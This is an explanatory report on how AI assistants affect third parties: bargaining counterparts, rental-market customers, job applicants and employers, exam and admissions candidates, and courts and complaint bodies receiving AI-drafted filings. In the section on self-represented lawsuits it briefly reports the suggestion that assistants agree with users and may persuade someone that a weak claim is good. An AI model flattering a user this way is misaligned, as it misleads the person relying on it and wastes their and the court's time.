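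Zhu, Thain and colleagues explain this by how people bargain. Without AI help, people tend to propose small, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which seem fair but leave value unclaimed. The model proposed larger trades, of 12 or 13 chips in total instead of about 10. Players who changed the Advisor's suggestion more often made the trade smaller than larger, and about 70% of players with a Coach ignored its comments on their offers. The Delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged. Those players could reject any swap that would leave them worse off, so the ones they accepted should have benefited them too.

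This account doesn't fit all the data. Players accepted almost as many AI offers in Advisor games as in Delegate games (158 and 160), and the trades created nearly as much value. Yet unassisted players in Advisor games gained nothing. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suspect that good bargainers chose to play by hand in Delegate games, where using the AI meant giving up control, and that these players would have done well anyway.

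There are other reasons to treat the 21.6% figure as tentative. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, or about one in six after a correction for three comparisons. The games without AI came from an earlier study of 216 people, so groups were not randomly assigned to play with or without it. "Unassisted" players made every offer by hand but could still let the Delegate answer other people's offers.

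The game favors trades that help both sides. Values are fixed, and the players will never meet again. They exchange offers with short reasons instead of talking, so nobody can wear the other side down over a long conversation. When people haggle over a single price, there is no better swap to find. How the AI bargains also matters, and a developer could give people either a cautious or an aggressive one. In the earlier study, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that language models in games like this made cautious, conceding offers, whereas agents built on a statistical model of the other players pushed aggressive trades and won the most.

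In *Choose Your Agent*, nobody could see who was using AI. When people think they can, the unassisted side may instead gain because others give AI players worse deals. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in threes over 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split that left out the third. The screen labeled some players as AI, although all of them were human. In mixed groups, players labeled AI earned £0.725 a round and players labeled human earned £0.879, compared with an average of £0.805 in groups where everyone was labeled human. Most of the gap came from worse terms, and the rest from other players leaving the "AI" out of deals. The penalty was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, so a user whose counterpart knows about the agent may lose some of what the agent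 would otherwise win.

### What happens when sellers change their prices

Companies negotiate with few of their customers, but they can change their terms for all of them. If many customers have assistants that avoid a fee, the company might raise its price, and people without an assistant would then pay both the higher price and the fee. Suppose a rental company earns $10 per customer from an insurance add-on that is selected by default. Half the customers get assistants that deselect it, so the company loses an average of $5 per customer and raises its price by $5 to break even. Customers with assistants now pay $5 less than before, and everyone else pays $5 more.

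Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this in a simulated car-rental market where language models play everyone, including the renters, their assistants and the six rental companies. Each company charges a daily rate near $70, which is below its cost, and makes up the difference with a refueling charge of up to $15 and an add-on of up to $12. An assistant can cancel the add-on online, but only the renter can refill the tank. Half of the 200 renters get an assistant, and a tenth of them never do. Huang and Xiao ran copies of each market with and without assistants, and with companies that could or could not change their terms, to separate the effect of the assistants from the companies' response.

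Renters whose assistants could cancel the add-on saved $13.70 a day when the companies could not respond. When the companies could respond, the saving fell to $8.70, about two thirds as much. They raised the daily rate by about $4.40 and cut their fees, recovering a little over half of the fee income they had lost. About $3.70 of the remaining saving was unrelated to fees. Unassisted renters in the simulation sometimes failed to book a car and had to take taxis, which the assistants prevented.

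Renters who never had an assistant paid about $0.40 a day more, with a margin of error from $0.60 less to $1.30 more. A simpler simulation without language models had predicted an increase of $3.60. The difference seems to come from the fees. A company can't tell who has an assistant, so it cuts fees for everybody, and unassisted renters got part of the rate increase back.

This result was fragile. The estimated burden on unassisted renters was $1.70 in the first ten markets and slightly below zero in the next twenty. It also depended on how the companies behaved. When Huang and Xiao used a different family of models for every role, the companies mostly dropped their fees, and unassisted renters saved $4.70. In another version, half the companies obstructed cancellation to protect their fees, and the estimated burden rose to $5.60, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The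 companies' behavior changed more between these markets than the assistants did. When a company accepted cancellations only by phone, renters with an assistant cancelled in time in only 13% of cases.

The simulated renters read the fine print on about 80% of days, whereas studies of real shoppers have found rates of 1% or less. In the market with the $5.60 burden, the renters didn't read the fine print. That market is therefore a more worrying guide to real customers than the headline result, even though its renters followed simple rules and did not resemble people in other ways.

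### Which negotiations cost the counterpart

The other side most clearly loses when only the price is being negotiated and the two sides would have reached a deal anyway. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Deng, 2026) registers a trial that could measure this loss in a real market. The plan was for 100 buyers to contact sellers 2,000 times on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, with different amounts of AI help. The main outcome is the discount buyers win. In a completed sale, the seller gives up exactly that amount, so this measure of the buyer's benefit would also capture the seller's loss. It would still leave out the time sellers spend answering messages that buyers can send with almost no effort.

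Pushing harder can also hurt the user. MIT Sloan describes a competition between negotiating agents in which one was told to win by ruthless tactics. Other agents kept walking away from it, and it ended up with little. Another agent, told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible, reached deals, created value and claimed plenty for itself. This gives companies a reason to build polite agents, but it doesn't protect counterparts, because a friendly agent that finds the extra $3,000 and takes all of it looks good to both sides.

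The counterpart can expect to gain when the two sides value several things differently and would have missed the trade without help, or when they would not have made a deal at all. Even then, the gain depends on how they split the added value. If the worker gets Fridays at home and a salary of $44,000, she takes all $3,000 of the added value, and the employer is as well off as without the assistant. At $43,000, the employer gets a third of it. At $47,000, the worker gets all $3,000 plus another $3,000 from the employer, and she rates that help the best of the three.

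## What does AI help do to other people in hiring, exams and admissions?

When an AI assistant improves someone's job application, the other applicants become less likely to get the job, and the employer has to choose among letters that the applicants may not have written. Rejected applicants don't have the option of turning down a bad offer, as someone negotiating a salary does.

### Why a tailored letter tells an employer anything

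The keen applicants in the earlier example stood out because only they were willing to spend three hours on a tailored letter. A letter can reveal ability in the same way if writing it takes able applicants less effort than weaker ones. The economist Michael Spence set out this theory of signals in 1973.

Suppose a tailored letter raises an applicant's chance of getting a $200 programming job by five percentage points, which makes the letter worth $10. A good programmer can see from the advertisement what the job involves and writes the letter in 15 minutes. If her time is worth $20 an hour, that costs her $5. A weaker programmer whose time is worth the same needs an hour to work out what the employer wants, which costs him $20. So she sends a tailored letter and he sends a standard one. An employer who favors tailored letters will tend to hire good programmers, which gives the employer a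 reason to keep favoring those letters.

If both programmers have an assistant that writes the letter in a minute, at a cost of 33 cents, both send tailored letters. The weaker programmer gains at first because the employer still trusts such letters, but after a few disappointing hires the employer starts ignoring them. The good programmer has then saved about $5 worth of time on each application but lost an advantage worth $10. This can happen even if every letter describes its sender accurately.

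### When employers got the help

Employers send signals too. A long, detailed job post used to take time to write, so applicants took it as a sign that the employer was serious, as the researcher Emma Wiles explains in MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*. Wiles and John Horton ran a field experiment on such posts, with employers as the users and jobseekers as the third parties. The results include a gain for one group and a loss for the other.

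*More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) reports the first version of the results. The experiment ran on a large online market for remote work, such as programming and design, from June 7 to July 20, 2023. It covered 181,962 newly registered employers who were starting to write their first job post. The platform offered a random half of them an AI-written draft. Employers who accepted the offer typed a sentence or two about the job, and a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, turned that into a full post they could edit. Three quarters of those offered a draft accepted, and most of them published it unedited.

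The paper later became Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, and some of the figures moved.

| Effect of offering the AI draft | March 2024 draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who publish a post | 20% more | 19% more |
| Time spent writing it | 40% less | 44% less |
| Chance that a post leads to a hire | 18% lower | 15% lower |
| Total number of hires | No change | No discernible change |
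| Loss to jobseekers | Not estimated in the abstract | Six times the value of the employers' saved time |

Any measure taken from the employers would count the tool as a success. They wanted it, it cut the average writing time from about eight minutes to four and a half, and more of them finished what they had started. (Only a quarter of first-time employers without the tool ever published their post.)

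According to the 2024 draft, employers with the tool received 475,585 applications and employers without it received 369,020. Most of the 106,565 extra applications went to the additional jobs that employers with the tool posted, and each post also drew about 5% more applications. But about 5% of employers in each group hired someone, so jobseekers sent more applications and got no more jobs.

In the draft's figures, employers with the tool published about 27,600 posts and saved 3.6 minutes on each, or roughly 1,650 hours in all. By this rough calculation, the extra applications would cancel that saving if each took a jobseeker just 56 seconds. The later version of Wiles and Horton puts a money value on both sides and finds that, for each post, jobseekers lost six times what employers gained from saving time. An online database of papers gives that version's sample as 180,324 employers and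 the net loss as $2.16 for every employer offered the tool, but its notes are partly machine-written and carry a warning that they may contain errors.

Wiles and Horton trace the missing hires to two causes. First, the tool made posting so easy that employers with little intention of hiring also posted jobs, some only to see who would apply. Employers with the tool also contacted about 16% fewer applicants per post. Second, the drafts were more generic. Instead of four years of Python, a post might list an experienced go-getter with a background in software, so applicants could not tell whether the job suited them. According to the latest abstract, which Wiles lists under *Works in Progress*, the generic drafts explain up to a fifth of the missing matches.

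Better models would solve only part of the problem. GPT-3.5 had only a sentence or two to work from, and a newer assistant could make posts less generic by asking the employer which programming languages the job needs. But that would do nothing about employers who don't intend to hire, who account for most of the shortfall, and a more convenient tool might attract more of them.

AI drafting also made the length of a job post a poor sign of how much time the employer had spent on it. Among employers without the tool, those who spent longer on a post wrote a longer one and got more applicants. AI-drafted posts were all roughly the same length, and the ones that employers had spent the least time on attracted more applicants, MIT Sloan reports.

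The difference between the two groups of employers may overstate how many more applications people sent, because both groups drew on the same jobseekers. Some people who answered an AI-drafted post might otherwise have answered one in the comparison group. But Wiles and Horton also followed the market after nearly all employers had the tool, when no comparison group was left to draw applications from, and the losses in efficiency persisted.

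### Freelancers who could no longer stand out

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies applicants' letters on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications.

Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal on nine questions, for a total between 0 and 18. Five questions, which counted double, asked whether the freelancer had engaged with the specific job, such as by showing they understood its goal. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English. A proposal the freelancer had copied almost word for word from an earlier one scored zero on the five job-specific questions.

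Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the scores behaved much as Spence's theory predicts:

- Freelancers who spent longer on a proposal got a higher score, even when the comparison was between two applications by the same person.
- Freelancers who spent longer were also more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating.
- A proposal one standard deviation better than another, which is a typical difference, improved the chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Prices ranged from $30 to $250.

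Only the five questions about the particular job seemed to matter to employers, while clear English and a professional tone had no detectable value. The signal took little time to produce even then, as the average freelancer applied less than a minute and a half after opening the post. That is still longer than the 56 seconds that would cancel the employers' savings in the job-post experiment, though the two platforms may differ.

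By spring 2024, the same difference in score was worth only about $15. Freelancer.com had added a tool that wrote a proposal with one click, and among proposals written with it, those that freelancers spent longer on scored lower. A high score no longer predicted that the freelancer would complete the job well. The average post also drew 63 applications instead of 29, so employers had far more to read.

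Many other things changed after 2022, including which coding jobs people outsourced. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. Each freelancer in the model has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. Effort is easier for more able freelancers. The proposal's score reflects that effort plus some luck, and the employer weighs the score, the price and the freelancer's record on the platform. Galdin and Silbert inferred abilities and costs from the prices and effort that real freelancers chose, assuming those choices were sensible.

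In the estimated model, employers would pay $97 more for a freelancer at the 80th percentile of ability than for one at the 20th. The scores are a decent guide to ability, with a correlation of 0.55. Ratings, past jobs and other information employers can see explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

Galdin and Silbert then removed the proposals from the model and let the market settle again, with employers choosing on price and record alone.

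| Outcome when proposals carry no information | Change |
|---|---|
| Hires from the most able fifth of freelancers | 19% fewer |
| Hires from the least able fifth | 14% more |
| Average wage | 5% lower |
| Jobs filled | 1.5% fewer |
| Freelancers' total gain from the market | 4% lower |
| Employers' total gain | Less than 1% higher |
| Everyone's gain together | 1% lower |

When applicants use AI to write their letters, able freelancers can no longer show that they are able. They have to compete on price instead, and they do worse because their costs tend to be higher. Employers get weaker workers but pay them less, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Asking employers whether AI-written letters had harmed them would turn up very little, because most of the loss falls on able freelancers who were not hired.

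Most of the change is a transfer from more able freelancers to less able ones, and the overall loss is small. But the more able freelancers lost work that employers would have given them had they known who could do it better. That is harder to defend than losing to a cheaper rival of equal skill, though people who think a transfer needs no justification may not object.

The 19% comes from a simulation, which assumes a larger change than the real market had seen. In 2024, employers still valued a tailored proposal more than half as much as they had before. The model also leaves out the other ways AI helps freelancers. An assistant that writes a weak programmer's proposal can also help him write the code, and then hiring him is less of a mistake than the model assumes. Galdin and Silbert inferred the freelancers' ability from their prices and the time they spent, and nobody tested it directly.

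### What employers look at instead

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examines how employers adjusted to an AI cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com. The platform launched the tool without warning on April 19, 2023, for freelancers on its more expensive membership plans. Employers could not see who had access or which letters the tool had written. The study covers 5.8 million applications for 114,244 web-programming and marketing jobs over the eight months around the launch. It measures tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post.

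Of the freelancers who had access, 65% tried the tool, and it wrote about 17% of all letters. Using it raised a letter's tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, a large increase, and the freelancers who had previously written the most generic letters improved the most. Access also raised a freelancer's chance of a callback, a private message from the employer, by about 5%, but that estimate was not robust. Even if it is right, it is hard to see as a gain for freelancers as a group. Those with access sent 85% of all applications, so their rivals mostly had the tool too, and interviews and hires on the platform did not rise overall.

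After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link with job offers became negative. The drop began in the first month and was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work. It also affected letters written without the tool. This is the study's clearest evidence of harm to third parties, because freelancers who still wrote each letter by hand got less credit for tailoring it, although some who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead.

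Employers relied more on freelancers' records. The link between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews, grew 22% stronger. That favors people with a record over the large group trying to get a first job. In Galdin and Silbert's data, freelancers who had never been hired on the platform sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% after it. If Galdin and Silbert are right that visible characteristics explain only about 3% of differences in ability, a record is also a poor substitute for the information employers used to get from cover letters.

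Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, hiring or completed jobs, although the simulation had predicted somewhat lower wages and slightly fewer hires. Their data end five months after the launch, when the link between tailoring and callbacks had weakened by about half. They call the result preliminary.

Most freelancers sent the AI's draft with little or no change, but letters edited for longer were more likely to lead to an offer, even when Cui and colleagues compared applications by the same person. An extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with an offer rate 0.29 percentage points higher, about two thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted letters. People may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing itself may not have led to the offers.

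Employers can also look for new evidence. Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an article from Galdin's business school, suggests measures such as live conversations, tests and hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. These would probably work, but they take more of everyone's time than a letter did, including that of applicants who never used an assistant.

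### When help makes the choice easier

So far the help has made applicants harder to tell apart, but that is not inevitable. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, describe an applicant's letter, or an entrepreneur's pitch, as a sum of four things:

quality = effort + expertise + AI boost + luck

The reader sees only the letter's overall quality, which combines the writer's expertise with the boost from AI, and wants to know the expertise. If AI improved every letter by the same amount, the reader could subtract that amount and would be no worse off. But when the boost differs from person to person, the reader cannot tell how much of a good letter's quality comes from AI. The covariance between boost and expertise matters most. It is positive when experts gain more from AI and negative when novices do.

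The reader's average error is (1 − ρ²) times the variance of expertise, where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the letter. In their own illustration, Cowgill and colleagues set the variances of expertise and luck to 1 and the variance of the boost to 2. If C is the covariance, then with AI

ρ² = (1 + C)² / (4 + 2C)

and without AI ρ² is one half.

| Who gains from AI | Reader's average error |
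|---|---|
| Nobody has it | 0.50 |
| Everyone gains equally | 0.50 |
| Gains differ but have nothing to do with expertise (C = 0) | 0.75 |
| Novices tend to gain more (C = −0.5) | 0.92 |
| Experts tend to gain more (C = 1) | 0.33 |

With these variances, AI makes the reader's choice easier once C exceeds about 0.62. Below that, the boost mostly adds noise.

Cowgill and colleagues then ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT for evaluators acting as employers and investors. The researchers knew each writer's real experience, so they could check the evaluators' guesses. With ChatGPT, the pitches were better and more alike, and the evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%. Evaluators also wanted 6% to 9% more information from other sources, such as background checks, which cost more than reading a pitch. Novices gained slightly more from ChatGPT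 than experts, though chance could explain the difference (p = 0.072).

The result was the opposite among writers from countries where English is not the main language. Experts gained considerably more than novices, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately when they could use ChatGPT. Poor English may have been hiding what the experts knew. For this group, help that benefits the user also benefits the employer, and only weaker candidates whom the language barrier had protected lose.

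The best evidence that help can be harmless to employers comes from a much larger experiment. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) studied nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labor market, some of whom got automatic help with the writing in their résumés. Employers hired the jobseekers with help 8% more often. Wiles's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in Labor Market Matching*, adds that employers also paid them 10% more. Employers' star ratings, the tone of their reviews and their rehiring gave no sign that they were later disappointed, as they should have been if the help had disguised weak workers.

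This is broadly consistent with the other findings because the tool mainly fixed spelling and grammar and did not write anything for a particular job. Wiles and colleagues argue that good writing on a résumé makes an applicant's ability easier for employers to see, rather than being a signal of ability itself. Galdin and Silbert likewise found that employers paid for proposals that engaged with their job, not for clean English. So an assistant probably does employers no harm by tidying up an applicant's account of her experience, but it probably does harm them by writing the part that used to show she had read the advertisement.

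Even the résumé experiment doesn't measure the effect on rival jobseekers. It shows that employers were content with the people they hired, but the 8% rise in hires among jobseekers who had help could mean that the platform filled more jobs or that these jobseekers got jobs that would otherwise have gone to others.

In *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, a university newsletter item from SUFE, Niccolò Zaccaria describes experiments he and other researchers ran on AI-written cover letters. Weaker candidates more often ended up in jobs that were too demanding for them and displaced stronger candidates. Some employers and workers gained, but total welfare fell. In one experiment, the researchers told recruiters which letters had been written with AI, as a disclosure rule under discussion in the European Union would require.

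### Exams with a pass mark and exams that rank

One student's use of an AI assistant can hurt other students' results, depending on how the exam is graded. If a scholarship goes to the top tenth of a class, a student who uses an assistant to get into that group pushes someone else out. A driving test has a fixed pass mark, so one person's higher score doesn't make anyone else fail.

When an exam has a fixed pass mark, nobody fails because someone else got help, but people who rely on the certificate lose out. Suppose 100 people take a food-safety test at home, 70 of them know the material and pass, and an AI assistant helps another 15 pass. A restaurant that hires a certificate holder could previously be sure the person knew the rules, but now the chance is 70 in 85, or 82%. The 70 are also worse off if restaurants start retesting everybody.

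Some exams with a pass mark actually rank candidates against each other. If examiners set the mark after seeing the results, so that about the same share passes each year, each candidate who passes only because of an AI assistant causes someone else to fail.

The best-known test of AI answers in a real exam is now mostly of historical interest. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4 to unsupervised psychology exams at the University of Reading in the UK, under the names of invented students. The markers, who did not know about the test, failed to flag 94% of the AI scripts. On average, the AI scripts scored half a grade band higher than those of real students. On any given module, they had an 83.4% chance of outscoring the same number of randomly chosen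 student scripts.

The real students took the exams at home and may have used AI too, which would make the gap an underestimate. Much stronger models have also appeared since. The test measured only how well the AI scripts did, and any harm to the other students depends on how the university used the marks.

UK grade bands are mostly ten marks wide, so half a band is about five marks. Suppose marks in a class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 marks, an AI assistant adds five marks to each user's score, and the top tenth of the class gets the highest grade.

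| Share of the class with help | Chance of the top grade with help | Chance without help |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10% |
| 20% | 18% | 8% |
| 50% | 14% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | 4% |
| 100% | 10% | – |

If a student refuses the help while others take it up, her chance falls from 10% to 4%. The students who use it end up almost where they began, like the two contestants described earlier who both had an assistant. Under a fixed cut-off, her chance would stay at 10% however many classmates had help, but theirs would rise to 22% and the grade would become less informative.

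The calculation assumes that everyone gains the same five marks, but a student who already writes better than the assistant gains nothing, and a weak one may gain far more than five. Class rankings would then change even if everyone had help, and marks would be a worse measure of who had learned the subject.

### Places that only one applicant can have

University admissions work like the top grade whenever there are more good applicants than places. The table also describes a course that admits 100 of 1,000 applicants. If 800 of them have help and the other 200 come from schools where nobody uses an assistant, those 200 can expect about 9 places instead of 20. Reserving 20 places for them would restore their share, but any of the 200 who then began to use an assistant would displace another of the 200.

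Admissions staff, like the employers on Freelancer.com, generally can't tell who used an assistant. Gandil and Leuven (2022), whose work Galdin and Silbert cite, found that written essays are an important signal of student quality in college admissions. If able students can write essays with less effort than weaker students, essays should lose their value as a signal in the same way the proposals did. Admissions staff would then have to rely more on grades and test results, much as employers turned to reputation scores. Applicants whose essays were better than their records, for instance because they went to a bad school, would have the most to lose.

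Admissions essays have always partly reflected help unrelated to the student's ability, since some families pay for coaching and some parents edit every draft. In Cowgill and colleagues' terms, an assistant that gave everyone the same help could make those differences matter less. Readers might then judge applicants more accurately even though each essay took less work. Whether this outweighs the information lost when essays take less work depends on how much the old essays reflected coaching and how evenly applicants use the new help. An applicant who can afford both an assistant and a coach may still have an advantage.

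## How much work do AI-written claims, complaints and code create for those who must read them?

AI assistants have made it much quicker to write a lawsuit or a complaint, but someone still has to read, check and answer it. An employer who receives too many polished cover letters can stop reading them and choose applicants another way, but courts, councils and ombudsmen usually have to deal with whatever people send.

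### How the effort of writing kept numbers down

People tend to make a claim when they expect the gain to be worth more than the time and money it takes. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) point out in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* that this describes large groups better than individuals. Suppose that complaining to an ombudsman is free and a successful complaint brings $600. A strong complaint has an 80% chance of success and a weak one 10%. Writing a complaint takes five hours for someone who writes easily and 30 for someone who struggles with writing, but with an assistant it takes either of them one hour. Everyone values an hour at $20.

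| Complainant | Expected gain | Cost of writing alone | Cost with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claim, writes easily | $480 | $100 | $20 |
| Strong claim, struggles to write | $480 | $600 | $20 |
| Weak claim, writes easily | $60 | $100 | $20 |
| Weak claim, struggles to write | $60 | $600 | $20 |

Suppose four people could each complain to an ombudsman, but only one would do so without an AI assistant. With an assistant, all four complain. The effort of writing had spared the ombudsman two weak complaints, but it had also kept out someone who would probably have won. It was a crude filter because it depended on how well people wrote as well as on whether they were right.

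Complaints also used to be short because each extra page took the writer more time, so most people stopped once they had made their point. With an AI assistant, a long complaint is often quicker to produce than a short one, as it was for the tenant who wanted her deposit back.

The extra reading delays other people. Suppose that tenant's six pages took the caseworker 40 minutes longer than one page would have, and 30 complainants are waiting behind the tenant. Each waits 40 minutes longer, or 20 hours in total, while the tenant saved five minutes by not trimming the letter. An hour of waiting burdens people much less than an hour of work, and 40 minutes hardly matters to someone who expects an answer next month. But when many letters are long, delays grow much faster than letter length.

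In the simplest textbook model of a queue, files arrive at random and vary widely in how long they take. If a file takes t hours on average, and files fill a share b of the caseworker's time, the average wait before she opens a new file is

wait = t · b / (1 − b)

Say four files arrive every five hours.

| Average time per file | Share of her time filled | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 80% | 4 hours |
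| 66 minutes | 88% | 8 hours |
| 72 minutes | 96% | 29 hours |
| 75 minutes | 100% | Grows without limit |

Ten percent more reading doubles the wait, and with 25% more she never catches up. If files had initially filled only 40% of her time, the same 10% would have raised the wait from 40 minutes to 52. So how much one long letter delays other people depends mostly on how busy the office already is. Schmitz and colleagues note that many public services run close to capacity because budgets are tight or the law requires them to keep overheads low.

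### Lawsuits without lawyers

US federal courts are a good place to look for such effects because they keep detailed records and can't turn cases away in bulk. Anyone may sue there without a lawyer, but it is hard. The plaintiff must pay a $405 fee, show that the court has power to hear the case, and set out enough facts for a judge to find the claim plausible.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases each year involved someone representing themselves. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number of cases with lawyers hardly changed.

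The rise came almost entirely from plaintiffs. People suing without a lawyer filed 39,167 cases in 2025, up from an average of 19,705 a year from 2015 to 2022, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. If lawyers had simply become harder to afford, more defendants should have gone without them too. The growth was also greatest in cases that mainly require a clear written account of what happened, such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure. Self-representation barely grew in patent and securities cases, which require much more than a well-written complaint.

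Without AI assistants, some of these plaintiffs might have hired a lawyer, and others would not have sued at all. A plaintiff who would not have sued brings the courts a whole new case, whereas one who would have hired a lawyer adds only the extra work judges do for people without one, such as reading their documents generously and explaining procedure. Since the number of cases with lawyers didn't fall, most of the growth looks like new cases, although lawyers could have replaced the clients they lost with new ones.

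Shah and Levy measured the work inside each case by counting entries on its docket, the court's running record of motions, responses, orders and hearing dates. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Each case had 38% more entries (23.3 instead of 16.9), which implies that there were also about 87% more cases per court. The 158% increase is the latest and highest reading, and the average for the whole period since late 2022 was 64%.

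Entries in cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case. Lawyers can draft faster with AI too, and a longer filing from one side gives the other more to answer, so both sides may be adding to the court's work.

Docket entries are an imperfect measure of reading because a one-line notice of a hearing counts as much as a forty-page motion, and some entries are the court's own orders. The data come from 54 of the 94 federal districts, though these districts cover about 80% of self-represented cases.

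So far, the evidence from federal courts shows more work but not the longer delays that the queue model predicts. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases filed since 2023 finish within 180 days about as often as those filed from 2015 to 2019, and cases with lawyers show no clear slowdown either. Judges may have had time to spare, or they may be working longer hours or giving each case less thought, which wouldn't appear in the records. It is also too early to tell whether cases that take several years have slowed.

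### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Shah and Levy also checked whether complaints contained AI-written text. They took 200 complaints at random from each year from 2019 to 2026, or 1,600 in all, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. After that, the share rose each year:

| Year | Complaints flagged as containing AI text |
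|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 10.5% |
| 2026 (early) | 18.0% |

The detector raised only one false alarm in 800, so its errors are unlikely to explain the later figures. But the sample includes complaints by lawyers and probably contains too few by people without them, because mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents to the public archive it comes from. The test therefore shows that AI text has become common in federal complaints generally, but not how many of the additional self-represented plaintiffs used AI or whether those who did would have sued anyway.

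Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, so there are no courts without it to compare with. They can only compare with earlier years, and other things could have changed since then, such as legal-aid funding or people's willingness to sue. Still, the share had held steady through a recession and several surges of litigation. The rise is also too widespread for a local explanation, because all but six states had more self-represented filings in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

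The timing is less clear, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 but the share of self-represented cases didn't rise until the 2024 fiscal year. People may have needed time to discover that an assistant could help them sue, and the detector's results rose with a similar lag. But a different cause that began in 2024 would produce the same pattern. AI probably explains a good part of the increase, but the data don't show how much.

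### How AI-written complaints fare in court

If AI assistants lead people to file weaker claims, a larger share of cases should fail. Shah and Levy found little sign of this among cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% of self-represented cases before ChatGPT's release and 63% after, while settlements rose from about 20% to 23% and outright wins stayed below 1%.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 individual complaints by self-represented (*pro se*) plaintiffs. They came from civil rights cases and cases under various other federal statutes, the two groups where self-representation had grown most. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features common in AI text: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and varied vocabulary. A complaint with a high enough combined score got an AI flag. Among complaints that didn't use a standard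 court form, the flagged share was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before.

| Cases without a standard form, filed after ChatGPT | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

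The flagged complaints had more legal citations but fared worse. The difference in wins could easily be chance, since only 47 flagged cases reached a clear judgment. The differences in dismissals and early endings are harder to attribute to chance. When a case ends early, the defendant doesn't have to answer the complaint, but someone at the court still has to read it first, including the citations.

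Cohen-Sasson's results are compatible with the stable outcomes that Shah and Levy found. About 17% of the finished cases that Cohen-Sasson compared had a flag. If flagged cases were 7.5 percentage points more likely to end in dismissal, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only about 1.3 points, which is easy to miss in data that vary from quarter to quarter.

The flag is only a proxy for AI use. Some people naturally write in the style it detects, and some unflagged plaintiffs probably used AI and then rewrote the text. Both errors would tend to make the groups look more alike than they are. The comparison also includes only cases that have ended, so if strong cases take longer, it leaves many of them out.

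The gap also does not prove that using AI makes a complaint worse. People with weak claims may be more likely to use AI because no lawyer would take their case. Cohen-Sasson suggests that assistants may be better at producing fluent, heavily cited prose than at setting out the particular facts that make a claim plausible. Another suggestion is that assistants tend to agree with their users, and so may convince someone with a poor case that it is good. The plaintiff could rate such an assistant highly on the day it drafts the complaint, but the complaint could waste both the plaintiff's and the court's time months later.

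### Councils, tribunals and ombudsmen

Most complaints never reach a court, and evidence about them is weaker. In late 2026, the Guardian gathered accounts from British councils, MPs' offices and employers. The fullest summary is by Media Drum World, whose newsdesk compiled it with AI-assisted tools, though UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints* gives the same figures for complaint length and for Transport for London. The table below separates the numbers that institutions recorded from what their staff or advisers believe. It also includes two bodies that settle disputes between consumers and financial firms. LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman* reports the UK ombudsman's forecast, and Daily Maverick's *Financial ombud claws back R443m for consumers but the cases carry warnings* (2026) gives the South African case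 numbers.

| Institution | Recorded numbers | Impressions and estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Transport for London | 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, 5% above the previous record | Appeals that look AI-written and make inaccurate technical claims |
| UK employment tribunals | 14,000 new single claims from April to June, up 28% in a year | Employers get long AI-written letters that inflate minor incidents |
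| English councils | None reported | Complaints have grown from about two pages to 20 |
| MPs' offices | Casework has at least doubled where offices keep figures, a union official says | Half of one office's emails involve AI |
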